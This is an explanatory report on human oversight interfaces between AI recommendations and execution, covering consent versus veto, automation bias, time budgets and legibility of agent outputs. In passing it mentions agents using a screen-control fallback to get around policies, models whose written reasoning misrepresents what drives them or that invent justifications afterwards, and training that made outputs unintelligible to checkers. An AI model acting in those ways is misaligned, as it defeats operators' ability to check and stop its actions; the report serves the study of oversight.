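# Human-on-the-Loop Interfaces for AI Decision Support: Intervening Between Recommendation and Execution

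## The step between recommendation and execution, and why people miss errors there

A human-on-the-loop interface consists of the screens, alarms and controls through which a person supervises an automated system and can stop or change what it is about to do. These interfaces are used wherever computers propose actions with real effects, including in electricity control rooms, cockpits, hospitals and military headquarters, and by programmers whose AI agents propose commands for a live server. The AI system provides decision support by analysing a situation and proposing a response. A person may then have a moment to read, correct or refuse the response before it takes effect. Designers often rely on that moment as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. How much protection it gives depends on how it is designed and on people's tendency to go along with what a machine proposes.

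In this report, a *recommendation* is an output that proposes what to do and has no effect until someone or something acts on it. A *command* is an instruction specific enough for a person or machine to carry out as it stands. *Execution* is the moment when a command starts to change something outside the system that produced it. The *operator* is the person who supervises the system and has the authority to intervene. An *intervention point* is a place between recommendation and execution where the operator can inspect, change, delay or stop a command.

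### One command from start to finish

In an invented example, an AI system in the control room of a regional electricity network proposes 200 switching commands during an eight-hour shift. Each command opens or closes a switch, which changes the current's path. Two of the 200 commands are harmful. The operator needs 60 seconds to check one command properly.

One of these commands begins as sensor data showing that a line into a suburb carries more current than it should. The system estimates that the line will overheat within the hour and recommends moving part of the load to a neighbouring line. It turns the recommendation into a command to close switch 31 and then open breaker 12. Authorisation comes next, and may be a click by the operator, a timer running out or a standing rule that allows such commands. Execution begins when switch 31 starts to move. Suppose this is one of the two harmful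 commands. A repair crew is working on the neighbouring line, and its work permit is in a database that the AI system does not read.

People could act at several places along this path:

- **Data.** A technician could repair a faulty sensor or enter the permit where the system can read it. No recommendation exists yet, so this is prevention.
- **Recommendation.** The operator could prefer another remedy, such as asking a large factory to reduce its demand.
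- **Command.** The operator could keep the plan and change the details, sending the load through a different switch.
- **Authorisation.** The operator could withhold approval, delay the command or veto it.
- **After execution.** The operator could open switch 31 again, which is repair, and for the crew it may come too late.

An interface can also merge some of these places. If it shows the recommendation and the finished command as one line with one button beside it, the operator has a single chance to intervene and no obvious way to accept the plan while changing the switch.

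### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known description of how a person and a computer can divide such a decision comes from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms. Most later writers use the shorter wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The following table paraphrases that wording.

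| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Choosing among the few, and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Executes its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or withholding approval |
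| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | Vetoing in time |
| 7 | Executes, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the person only if asked | Asking afterwards |
| 9 | Executes, and informs the person only if it decides to | Reading whatever report arrives |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 matter most for the design of an intervention point. The same operator can see the same suggestion on the same screen at both levels, which differ only when the operator does nothing. At level 5, which requires *consent*, the command to close switch 31 waits for approval, and the line may overheat while the operator is on the telephone. At level 6, which allows a *veto*, the switch closes unless the operator objects before the time runs out. Inattention therefore delays sound commands under consent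 and lets harmful ones through under veto. Since 198 of the 200 commands in the example are sound, a manager who looks only at delays will find veto attractive.

The wording of level 6 has changed in a way that matters for this choice. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw, et al., 2011) shows that in the 1978 table, the computer informed the person "in plenty of time to stop it". In the 2000 version, the person has a restricted time, with no suggestion that it is sufficient. A five-second countdown satisfies the later wording but may well fail the earlier one.

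Johnson and colleagues have broader objections to the scale. Sheridan and Verplank designed it for "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines. The numbers also don't reliably measure who holds power. At level 3 the computer only narrows the options, but this may determine the decision if the operator has no other way to learn what the options were. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. They remain useful for their original purpose of asking who must do what before a particular command runs.

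Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed part of the problem by separating four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the invented control room, gathering and analysis are almost wholly automatic, choice is at level 4, and execution is at level 5 or 6. Separating the stages helps to locate errors. The mistake about the repair crew arises in the first stage, where the permit is missing, but the operator sees it only in the third, as a proposal to move load. The proposal is sensible given the data on the screen, so an operator who checks only whether the choice follows from the data will approve it.

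It also matters which stage the person takes part in, and adding a person to a stage doesn't guarantee that it will go better. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 laboratory experiment, found that performance was significantly worse when people and a computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered operators' workload and improved their understanding of the situation, but raised overall performance only slightly.

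### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. A *human in the loop* must approve a command before it runs. *Human on the loop* has two meanings. In the strict sense, the person has a veto, and the system proceeds unless they intervene. In the loose sense, the term covers any supervision that allows changes before execution, even if nothing runs without approval. Anyone buying or judging a system under this label therefore has to find out what happens to a command when nobody responds. *Out of the loop* most often describes a system that runs without a person who could intervene, but psychologists also use it for an operator who still has the controls but has lost track of what the system is doing.

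*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) favors dropping the loop metaphor. It argues that the metaphor fits a robot because information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to motors, so a person can take a place in a real circuit. A system that recommends a decision has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means only keeping them informed, so the phrase can suggest control where a person merely receives information. The paper compares its use in marketing to greenwashing. This criticism of the slogan is fair, but there is still a real difference between waiting for approval and running by default, and it needs a name.

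Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch. The change from gate to switch falls between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, where it appears as just another increment. On this account, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine.

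Their treatment of time is also helpful, because it depends on whether the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. A supervisor who reviews a batch of commands three hours after the system produced them can still stop any one of them if they haven't been released. Baum and Laux also place on the loop an auditor who reads last week's logs and adjusts the system, and a manager who sets limits in advance, which is wider than the strict sense of the phrase. The auditor may improve next week's commands and the manager may rule out whole classes of bad ones, but neither can stop switch 31 this morning. For some actions, only advance limits are possible. A driver can adjust the settings of a car's emergency braking beforehand, but the braking itself is over before the driver could correct it.

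Baum and Laux point out that a person who must approve every decision, but clicks "approve" without judgement, is in the loop yet provides no oversight. They think a well-prepared person with a veto may give better protection. In both arrangements the operator has to notice when a command is bad, and experiments since the 1990s have shown that people often do not.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice and to discount contrary evidence or fail to look for it. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when an operator misses an overheating transformer that the control-room system failed to detect. In an error of *commission*, a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when the operator approves closing switch 31 although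 the repair crew's permit is on file. An approval screen can at best prevent errors of commission, because it shows only the commands the system proposed, not the problems it failed to detect.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a simple desktop simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid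 failed to announce six, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gave the rates as 41 and 3 per cent. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59 per cent accuracy.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, or 65 per cent. Almost a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none.

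The aid was nevertheless useful. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those who did not. An organisation that looked only at the total would have adopted the aid, perhaps rightly, and missed the new errors that came with it.

The students put the aid's reliability at only about 82 per cent, when it was right 94 per cent of the time, yet they still followed its recommendations. Excessive trust therefore does not fully explain the result. Errors correlated more strongly with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (0.44 for one type of error and 0.66 for the other). A correlation among 39 students cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first, but it suggests that telling operators a system is fallible will not help much by itself.

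Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not affect either type of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every directive. Instructing students that they must check each directive had no reliable effect. Students who were taught about the two types of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they did not miss fewer unannounced events.

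These students were doing a simplified task with nothing at stake, but professionals have made similar errors. Aviation Today described a trial in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them during preparation of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The student task was also easier than most real ones in one respect, because the accurate instruments were on the same screen as the bad advice, whereas the control-room operator has to open another database to find the permit.

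The aid in the student experiments was a simple prompter, but the problem persists with today's far more capable AI systems. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also did worse when the AI was better than the person, and showed gains when it was not. These results do not measure automation bias directly, because joint performance falls when people override good advice as well as when they accept bad advice. They are still evidence against the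 assumption that a human check can only improve a decision.

There will also be errors to catch, because testing before release cannot anticipate every failure, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Good benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. They cite a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They also list risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and note the growing use of AI agents that operate with reduced human oversight. How often an operator would follow a wrong command from such a system depends on the task and the interface, so the 65 per cent from a student flight simulator does not predict the rate in a control room.

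### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. Drawing on chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, she observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with monitoring the automation and doing the tasks the designers could not think how to automate.

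People are bad at monitoring. Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is difficult too. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must step in suddenly has to act on minimal information, with skills that have faded through lack of use.

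Bainbridge's most serious point is that an organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it does the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called this check "an impossible task". She proposed that where people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient.

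The half-hour limit applies best to veto interfaces, where the operator watches commands go by and rarely has to act. An operator who must answer a request every few minutes is busy, so the more likely danger is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that comes with answering many requests. Bainbridge's argument about the check itself applies in both cases.

In the invented control room, the operator receives 200 commands in an eight-hour shift, an average of one every 144 seconds. Checking them all properly takes 200 minutes, about 42 per cent of the shift, which seems feasible if the operator has little else to do. But commands do not arrive evenly. If a storm produces 30 commands in ten minutes, checking them takes half an hour. Harmful commands appear only about once every four hours, so an operator who checks each command nearly always finds that the system was right. An operator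 who approves everything unread makes the correct decision 99 per cent of the time, in 198 cases out of 200. But that operator's *catch rate*, the share of bad commands stopped or corrected before execution, is zero. A colleague who checks every command and stops both harmful ones has a catch rate of 100 per cent, yet their approval logs differ by only two entries.

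## Deciding where operators can intervene and how long they have

An operator can stop a bad command only if the interface lets them intervene. Whether it does depends mostly on what the designer decides before the shift begins: where the operator can step in, what happens to a command when nobody responds, and how much time passes before it runs.

### Four places to step in

An operator can influence an action before the system generates options, when it has produced a plan, when a single command is ready to run, or after execution. Strictly, only the plan and command stages are intervention points, but a strong check at one stage can often make up for a weak one at another, so a designer has to consider all four together.

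Before the system generates options, an operator can set limits on what it may propose. In the invented control room, the operator could bar switching on the neighbouring line until the repair crew signs off, and the system would not propose closing switch 31 before then. Such a limit needs no attention when recommendations arrive, and it holds however fast the system works. But it covers only dangers that somebody foresaw, and somebody has to keep it current. A limit the operator set at eight in the morning may not cover a crew that starts work at noon.

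An operator who reviews the plan sees the whole remedy and can catch a wrong goal or a harmful combination of steps. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI systems that act on software and equipment, that a series of individually permitted operations can produce a result that nobody would permit. An operator who approves the operations one at a time may never see the combined result. But a plan leaves out details, so the operator may rightly approve moving the load, and the system may then produce a command for the wrong switch.

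Reviewing each command shows the operator those details when the information about the network is most current. But there are 200 commands in the shift and far fewer plans, and the review comes so late that refusing one command can leave a plan half finished. If the operator allows switch 31 to close and then refuses the command to open breaker 12, the network is left in a state that neither the operator nor the system planned. Zhu and Cai list approval requests that arrive after the meaningful decision among the ways human control fails.

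Even a correct check can go out of date. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that operate ordinary software, notes that a short delay can turn a sound action into a *time-of-check/time-of-use* failure, in which the situation changes between the check and the action. The operator might approve closing switch 31 at 10:00, but the crew might begin work at 10:02, before the switch closes at 10:03. To guard against this, an interface can recheck the important conditions just before execution and ask the operator again if any have changed.

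After execution, the operator depends on being able to undo the action. Zhu and Cai observe that an AI agent that edits code works on files whose earlier versions are saved, so a reviewer can see exactly what changed and can often restore what was there before. Many other actions cannot be undone, only compensated for. For example, if the recipient has already read a mistaken message, the operator can only send a correction.

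*Delayed commitment* lies between approval and undo. The system accepts a command but postpones its effect or makes it provisional. Some mail programs hold an outgoing message for a few seconds so that the sender can call it back. Juniper's router software can apply new network settings provisionally and restore the old ones unless the engineer confirms the change within a set time, ten minutes by default. The engineer can then judge the actual result instead of a forecast. If the change cuts the engineer off from the router, they can't confirm it, so the router restores the old settings. A provisional change would be useless for switch 31, because the danger to the crew begins when the switch closes.

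People are also less likely to notice a mistaken instruction the longer it takes to have an effect, because they forget what they expected to happen, according to Olson's (2001) *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review for the US Air Force's staff college. A wrong entry in a flight computer before taxiing may affect the aircraft only hours later, perhaps when a relief crew is flying. An interface that holds commands for hours should therefore show each one again, with its purpose, shortly before it takes effect.

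### Reversibility, severity and outsiders

Undo is a sufficient safeguard when the operator can notice a mistake and restore the earlier state before anyone is harmed. This depends as much on timing as on whether the action can be reversed. An operator can reconnect a hospital's power after four minutes, but a patient may die in that time. Conversely, an irreversible action may be harmless, such as deleting a duplicate meter reading.

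The form of a command does not reliably show how dangerous it is. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mouse click, which is about the smallest action an agent can take but may confirm a destructive operation. A typed system command usually leaves a clearer record, but it may reach more files, networks and programs at once. Two sets of controls can look equally capable but differ widely in how much damage they allow and how easily someone can reverse it. Zhu and Cai warn that if an agent with both kinds of control can fall back on operating a program through its screen, the same policies must apply there, or the agent can use the fallback to get around them.

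Undo is also less effective when an action affects outsiders. Zhu and Cai distinguish whoever gives an AI system its task, the operator who supervises it, and the people its actions affect. The last group may never have agreed to anything and may not know the system exists. Cancelling a booking or changing a shared document alters what these people do next, and restoring the record doesn't reverse that. They need their own ways to learn about an action, contest it and get a remedy. The repair crew is in this position, since it can't see the operator's screen. Electrical workers have long padlocked switches to keep them from moving while they work. A padlock on switch 31 would protect the crew even if the operator approved the command.

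The following table applies these considerations to the choice of place.

| If the command is wrong | Main safeguard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can restore the earlier state before anyone suffers harm | A log and an undo after execution | A new speed for a cooling fan |
| Outsiders will soon act on it | Delayed commitment | A notice telling customers about a power cut |
| The harm is severe or permanent, and there is time to check | Consent to the command, with the plan in view | Closing switch 31 |
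| The harm is severe and comes faster than anyone can check | Limits set in advance, with a physical lock where possible | Automatic switching within a fraction of a second |

### What happens when nobody answers

When the operator does not respond, a command waits under consent (level 5 of the ten-level scale) and runs under veto (level 6). Suppose that a share *p* of commands is harmful, that running a harmful command causes a loss *H*, and that delaying a sound one causes a loss *D*. The expected loss per unanswered command is then (1 − *p*) × *D* under consent and *p* × *H* under veto. In the control room *p* is 0.01, so veto is the better default only if *H* is less than 99 times *D*. If a delay usually wastes a little energy and a harmful command can injure a repair crew, consent is the better default, even though 99 per cent of the commands are sound.

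When an operator is overloaded under consent, unanswered commands pile up where a manager can see them, and the operator may start approving them unread to clear the queue. Under veto, commands run on time unless the operator stops them, so the log looks the same whether the operator checked them or was busy elsewhere.

Under consent, an unsure operator can use the waiting time to telephone the crew, but under veto, the operator must object before the countdown ends or the action goes ahead. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) studied this difficulty in air traffic control. Planners had proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only in exceptional situations. This arrangement, called *management by exception*, resembles a veto over a continuing process. The researchers brought together four working controllers, a pilot and a flight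 dispatcher, gave them the proposed rules, and asked them to handle invented incidents on drawings of future radar screens.

In one incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross when an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. The controllers considered taking command of all incoming aircraft, which one of them called "a mad scramble". They also considered controlling only the nearest few, but feared that mixing controlled and uncontrolled aircraft would make things worse. A general warning seemed pointless because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. They did not agree on when to intervene, how many aircraft to include or how much authority to take from the pilots, and in the end they did not intervene.

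Dekker and Woods concluded that the supervisor is in a double bind. Early intervention is hard to justify because there is little evidence of trouble, and by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to intervene usefully. They doubted that experience would solve this, because when a controller acts early and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the action was necessary. The study was small and exploratory, and participants had no hard time limit, so it cannot show how often real controllers would wait too long. In real traffic, however, they would have had less time to argue.

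An alarm that tells the operator when to step in leaves the timing to a threshold that designers typically set too early or too late. Dekker and Woods suggest that the machine should instead report continuously how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the operator can look into growing trouble before it becomes an emergency. Olson describes an accident that shows the value of this. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost an engine near San Francisco, and its autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, while the displays showed little sign of the effort. When the crew switched the autopilot off, the force needed to hold the aircraft surprised them, and it fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

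People may also do better overall under consent or veto than when the machine only advises them. In the experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants identified targets with help from drones at different levels of autonomy. Performance was significantly better, and stress and workload lower, at the two higher levels, consent and veto, than at the two lower ones. Stress was slightly higher under veto than under consent, and one participant disliked veto for "not having any control and just reviewing". These scores cover the whole task and do not measure how many of the drones' mistakes the participants stopped.

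In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a military essay, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer requiring consent because it keeps operators engaged, but they make an exception when almost no time is left. In those situations, waiting is itself harmful. If the overloaded line will fail in two minutes, waiting for consent may black out a suburb, while running the command unread may injure the crew.

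When the time runs out, the system has a third option, which is to carry out a simpler action that the operator approved in advance, such as disconnecting a factory that has agreed to short interruptions. This costs more than the best command would, but its effects are known. Designers should look for such a fallback before they let the system act unless vetoed because waiting is dangerous. If none exists, the choice depends on how harmful and how likely each error is.

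### The time budget

A veto works only if the operator has time to notice the command, understand it, decide and act before it executes. The following table gives invented but plausible times for switch 31.

| Step | Seconds | What happens | What makes it slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 | The operator looks up from another task and sees the command | A silent or crowded screen |
| Understand | 45 | The operator reads it, opens the permit database and finds the crew | Facts scattered over several systems |
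| Decide | 15 | The operator concludes that the switch must stay open | Doubt about whether to object |
| Act | 5 | The operator presses the veto and the signal reaches the switch | Menus, passwords and slow connections |

The total is 10 + 45 + 15 + 5 = 75 seconds. A designer might think a 60-second countdown is enough, because a proper check in the example, understanding and deciding, takes 60 seconds. The switch would then close 15 seconds before the veto reached it, even though the operator was at the desk, had no other commands to check and made no mistake.

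A 75-second window would not be enough either, because 75 seconds is a typical time for a check. If half of all checks take longer, half of the harmful commands would run before even a careful operator finished checking them. The window has to be long enough for slow checks, with extra time for commands that arrive together.

In the storm from the example, 30 commands arrive in ten minutes, or one every 20 seconds. With a 75-second window, an operator who skips commands that can no longer be checked in time can check about one in four, and the rest run unchecked. If the operator instead checks all 30 in order at 75 seconds each, the work takes 37 minutes 30 seconds. The last command arrives after 9 minutes 40 seconds, so its window would have to be almost 28 minutes long.

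A hold button stops the countdown without rejecting the command, so the operator needs only 15 seconds to notice the command and press the button. A 60-second window is then long enough for a single command, and the operator can take as long as necessary to check it. In effect, the operator changes that command from veto to consent. In the storm, pressing the button for every command would take 15 of every 20 seconds and leave almost no time for checking. The operator would end the ten minutes with 30 commands on hold and half an hour of work, which is acceptable if the lines can wait.

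Real operators may need much longer than ten seconds to notice a problem. Olson describes a Boeing 757 crew who accepted an unexpected change of approach to Cali, Colombia, in 1995 and had to hurry. They entered "R" for a beacon called Rozo, but the flight computer selected a different beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft almost completely around. The crew took almost a minute to realise they were flying the wrong way. The aircraft was descending among mountains and crashed into one.

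The last step can also take longer than a designer expects. In a survey that Olson cites, more than 75 per cent of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged a mode that made the autopilot climb while the pilots were trying to land. The design at the time did not let them override the autopilot by pushing on the controls, and they did not work out why the aircraft resisted them. It stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A designer who allows five seconds for acting is assuming that the stop control works in every mode and that the operator knows which control to use.

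Time pressure also makes operators' checks less accurate. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent under low time pressure to 83.7 per cent under high time pressure. Misses, the errors a veto is meant to prevent, rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4.0.

It is less clear that time pressure makes people accept more of a machine's mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy after seeing its answer fell by 44.4 per cent under high time pressure, 45.3 per cent under medium and 31.1 per cent under low. The differences were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition. Even under low time pressure, most participants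 failed to overturn its wrong answers. Operators therefore need a longer window to check a recommendation well, but having one does not ensure that they will.

### Why consent breaks down in the cockpit

Operators often have to answer quickly even when the system does nothing until they consent. An aircraft, for example, keeps moving while the pilot thinks. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well professional pilots make decisions under these conditions. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, called clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed and refused or corrected.

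*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier account of the research, defines two main types of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break a flight restriction or be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out differently. Olson and Sarter also varied time pressure, compared text with graphic displays, and examined the link that passes instructions into the aircraft's systems.

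The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and Olson and Sarter found that they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson gives the example of some flight computers that delete the altitude limits for the approach when a pilot enters a different landing runway, on the assumption that the pilot will want a new descent. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to obey those limits, but pilots often don't notice the deletion because they have no reason to look for it.

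This explains how an experienced person can consent carefully and still miss the problem. The pilot considers whether the instruction is sensible, and it is. To find the conflict, the pilot must predict everything the machine will do with the instruction and compare that with the displays. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the systems and to pilots' difficulty making such predictions. The control-room operator faces the same difficulty if the command to close switch 31 also cancels an alarm setting on the neighbouring line and the approval screen does not mention it.

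Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. It is therefore doubtful that teaching operators to distrust the automation would help them detect more conflicts.

In the 1999 simulator study that Olson describes in the later review, some pilots had a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Typing in the numbers was tedious, but it made pilots read them. A designer who removes such work should check whether it was helping the operator understand the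 command.

### Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence operators have very little time to decide, and waiting can be as deadly as acting. The US Army's Patriot system and the US Navy's Aegis system both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) shows that the two systems have almost the same operating modes. In one mode, the system identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire (consent). In another, the system fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person halts it (veto).

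Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot because operators facing a ballistic missile have very limited time to decide. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

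The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radar sites. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Waiting would have been the best intervention, but the crew did not know whether the target was a missile, and if it had been, the delay could have killed them.

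Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic rather than automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It criticised the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software as unsuited to the mission. Critics said the training relied on rote drills when crews needed practice in judgement. The training and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to fire early and trust the system. One researcher concluded that with inadequately trained staff, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system".

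The Navy organised its crews differently. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Despite this emphasis on human judgement, a 1991 training manual required crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it had not correctly answered a request to identify itself. The same manual warned that the equipment that sends these requests might be faulty.

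In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Later analysis found that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian boats and had warnings of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues present the two cases as examples of an Army bias towards the system and a Navy bias towards the human. A few accidents in different wars cannot establish which policy is safer, but they show that a person with authority to stop an attack may fail to use it after believing a machine that is wrong or misreading one that is right.

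### From recommendations to direct control

Data-centre cooling allows more time and has a better fallback. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out. DeepMind reported that the system could cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. The operators learned some useful practices from it but told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

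In 2018 DeepMind and Google announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would save the most energy within safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked them against the operators' limits before carrying them out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the ordinary automatic rules would take over. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. This was lower than the 2016 figure partly because the developers had restricted the system to a narrower range of settings for safety.

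After the change, people mainly set limits in advance and did not have to approve each of the 96 decisions that a five-minute cycle produces in an eight-hour shift. This arrangement suits cooling because temperatures in a large building usually change slowly enough for someone to notice a poor setting and correct it. The system can also return to its ordinary rules, which waste some energy but can keep the building running. The overloaded power line needs the same kind of fallback. An exit button would offer less protection in a system that switches high-voltage lines, because one command could do its damage before anyone pressed the button.

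By 2026 developers were trying to give general-purpose AI agents access to many kinds of equipment. Zhu and Cai describe a preview that Anthropic released in August 2026 of its Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer through which agents could find and operate programmable devices from different makers. Each user's setup determines the hardware limits, permitted commands and human supervision. They judge that robots and automated laboratories have shown that AI control is feasible under bounded conditions, but not that it is reliable when unattended in open settings. They also found that the evidence that agents can act on more kinds of systems is stronger than the evidence that people can verify those actions and recover from failures. An organisation that connects such an agent to a plant or a power network therefore still has to work out for itself which commands can wait, which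 it can reverse in time and what should happen if no operator responds.

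## Showing a command so that an operator can check it

An operator with plenty of time can still miss a bad command if the screen does not show what is wrong with it. Poor feedback was one reason the pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator missed conflicts. An approval screen that reads "Close switch 31, then open breaker 12" has the same defect. It states the instruction accurately but does not show the operator that a crew is working on the neighbouring line.

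A *legible output* is presented so that the intended operator can check it correctly in the time available. Legibility therefore depends on the operator and the time available as well as on the output itself. An engineer who can check a network diagram in a quiet minute may be unable to check the same diagram during a storm.

### From readable reasoning to checkable outputs

OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* (2023) listed "legibility of agent activity" among its practices for supervising AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. The more users know about an agent's actions and reasoning, the more easily they can notice trouble and intervene. OpenAI suggested showing them the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a language model produces before an answer or action. It also suggested a ledger of the agent's actions and the data the agent receives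 from other programs.

OpenAI warned in the same document that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down, so reading it can give users a false sense of security. An agent may also produce thousands of words per action. If a user asks it afterwards to justify an action, it is likely to make up reasons. OpenAI left open how to give users enough context before they approve an action.

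A year later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured legibility directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a language model to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

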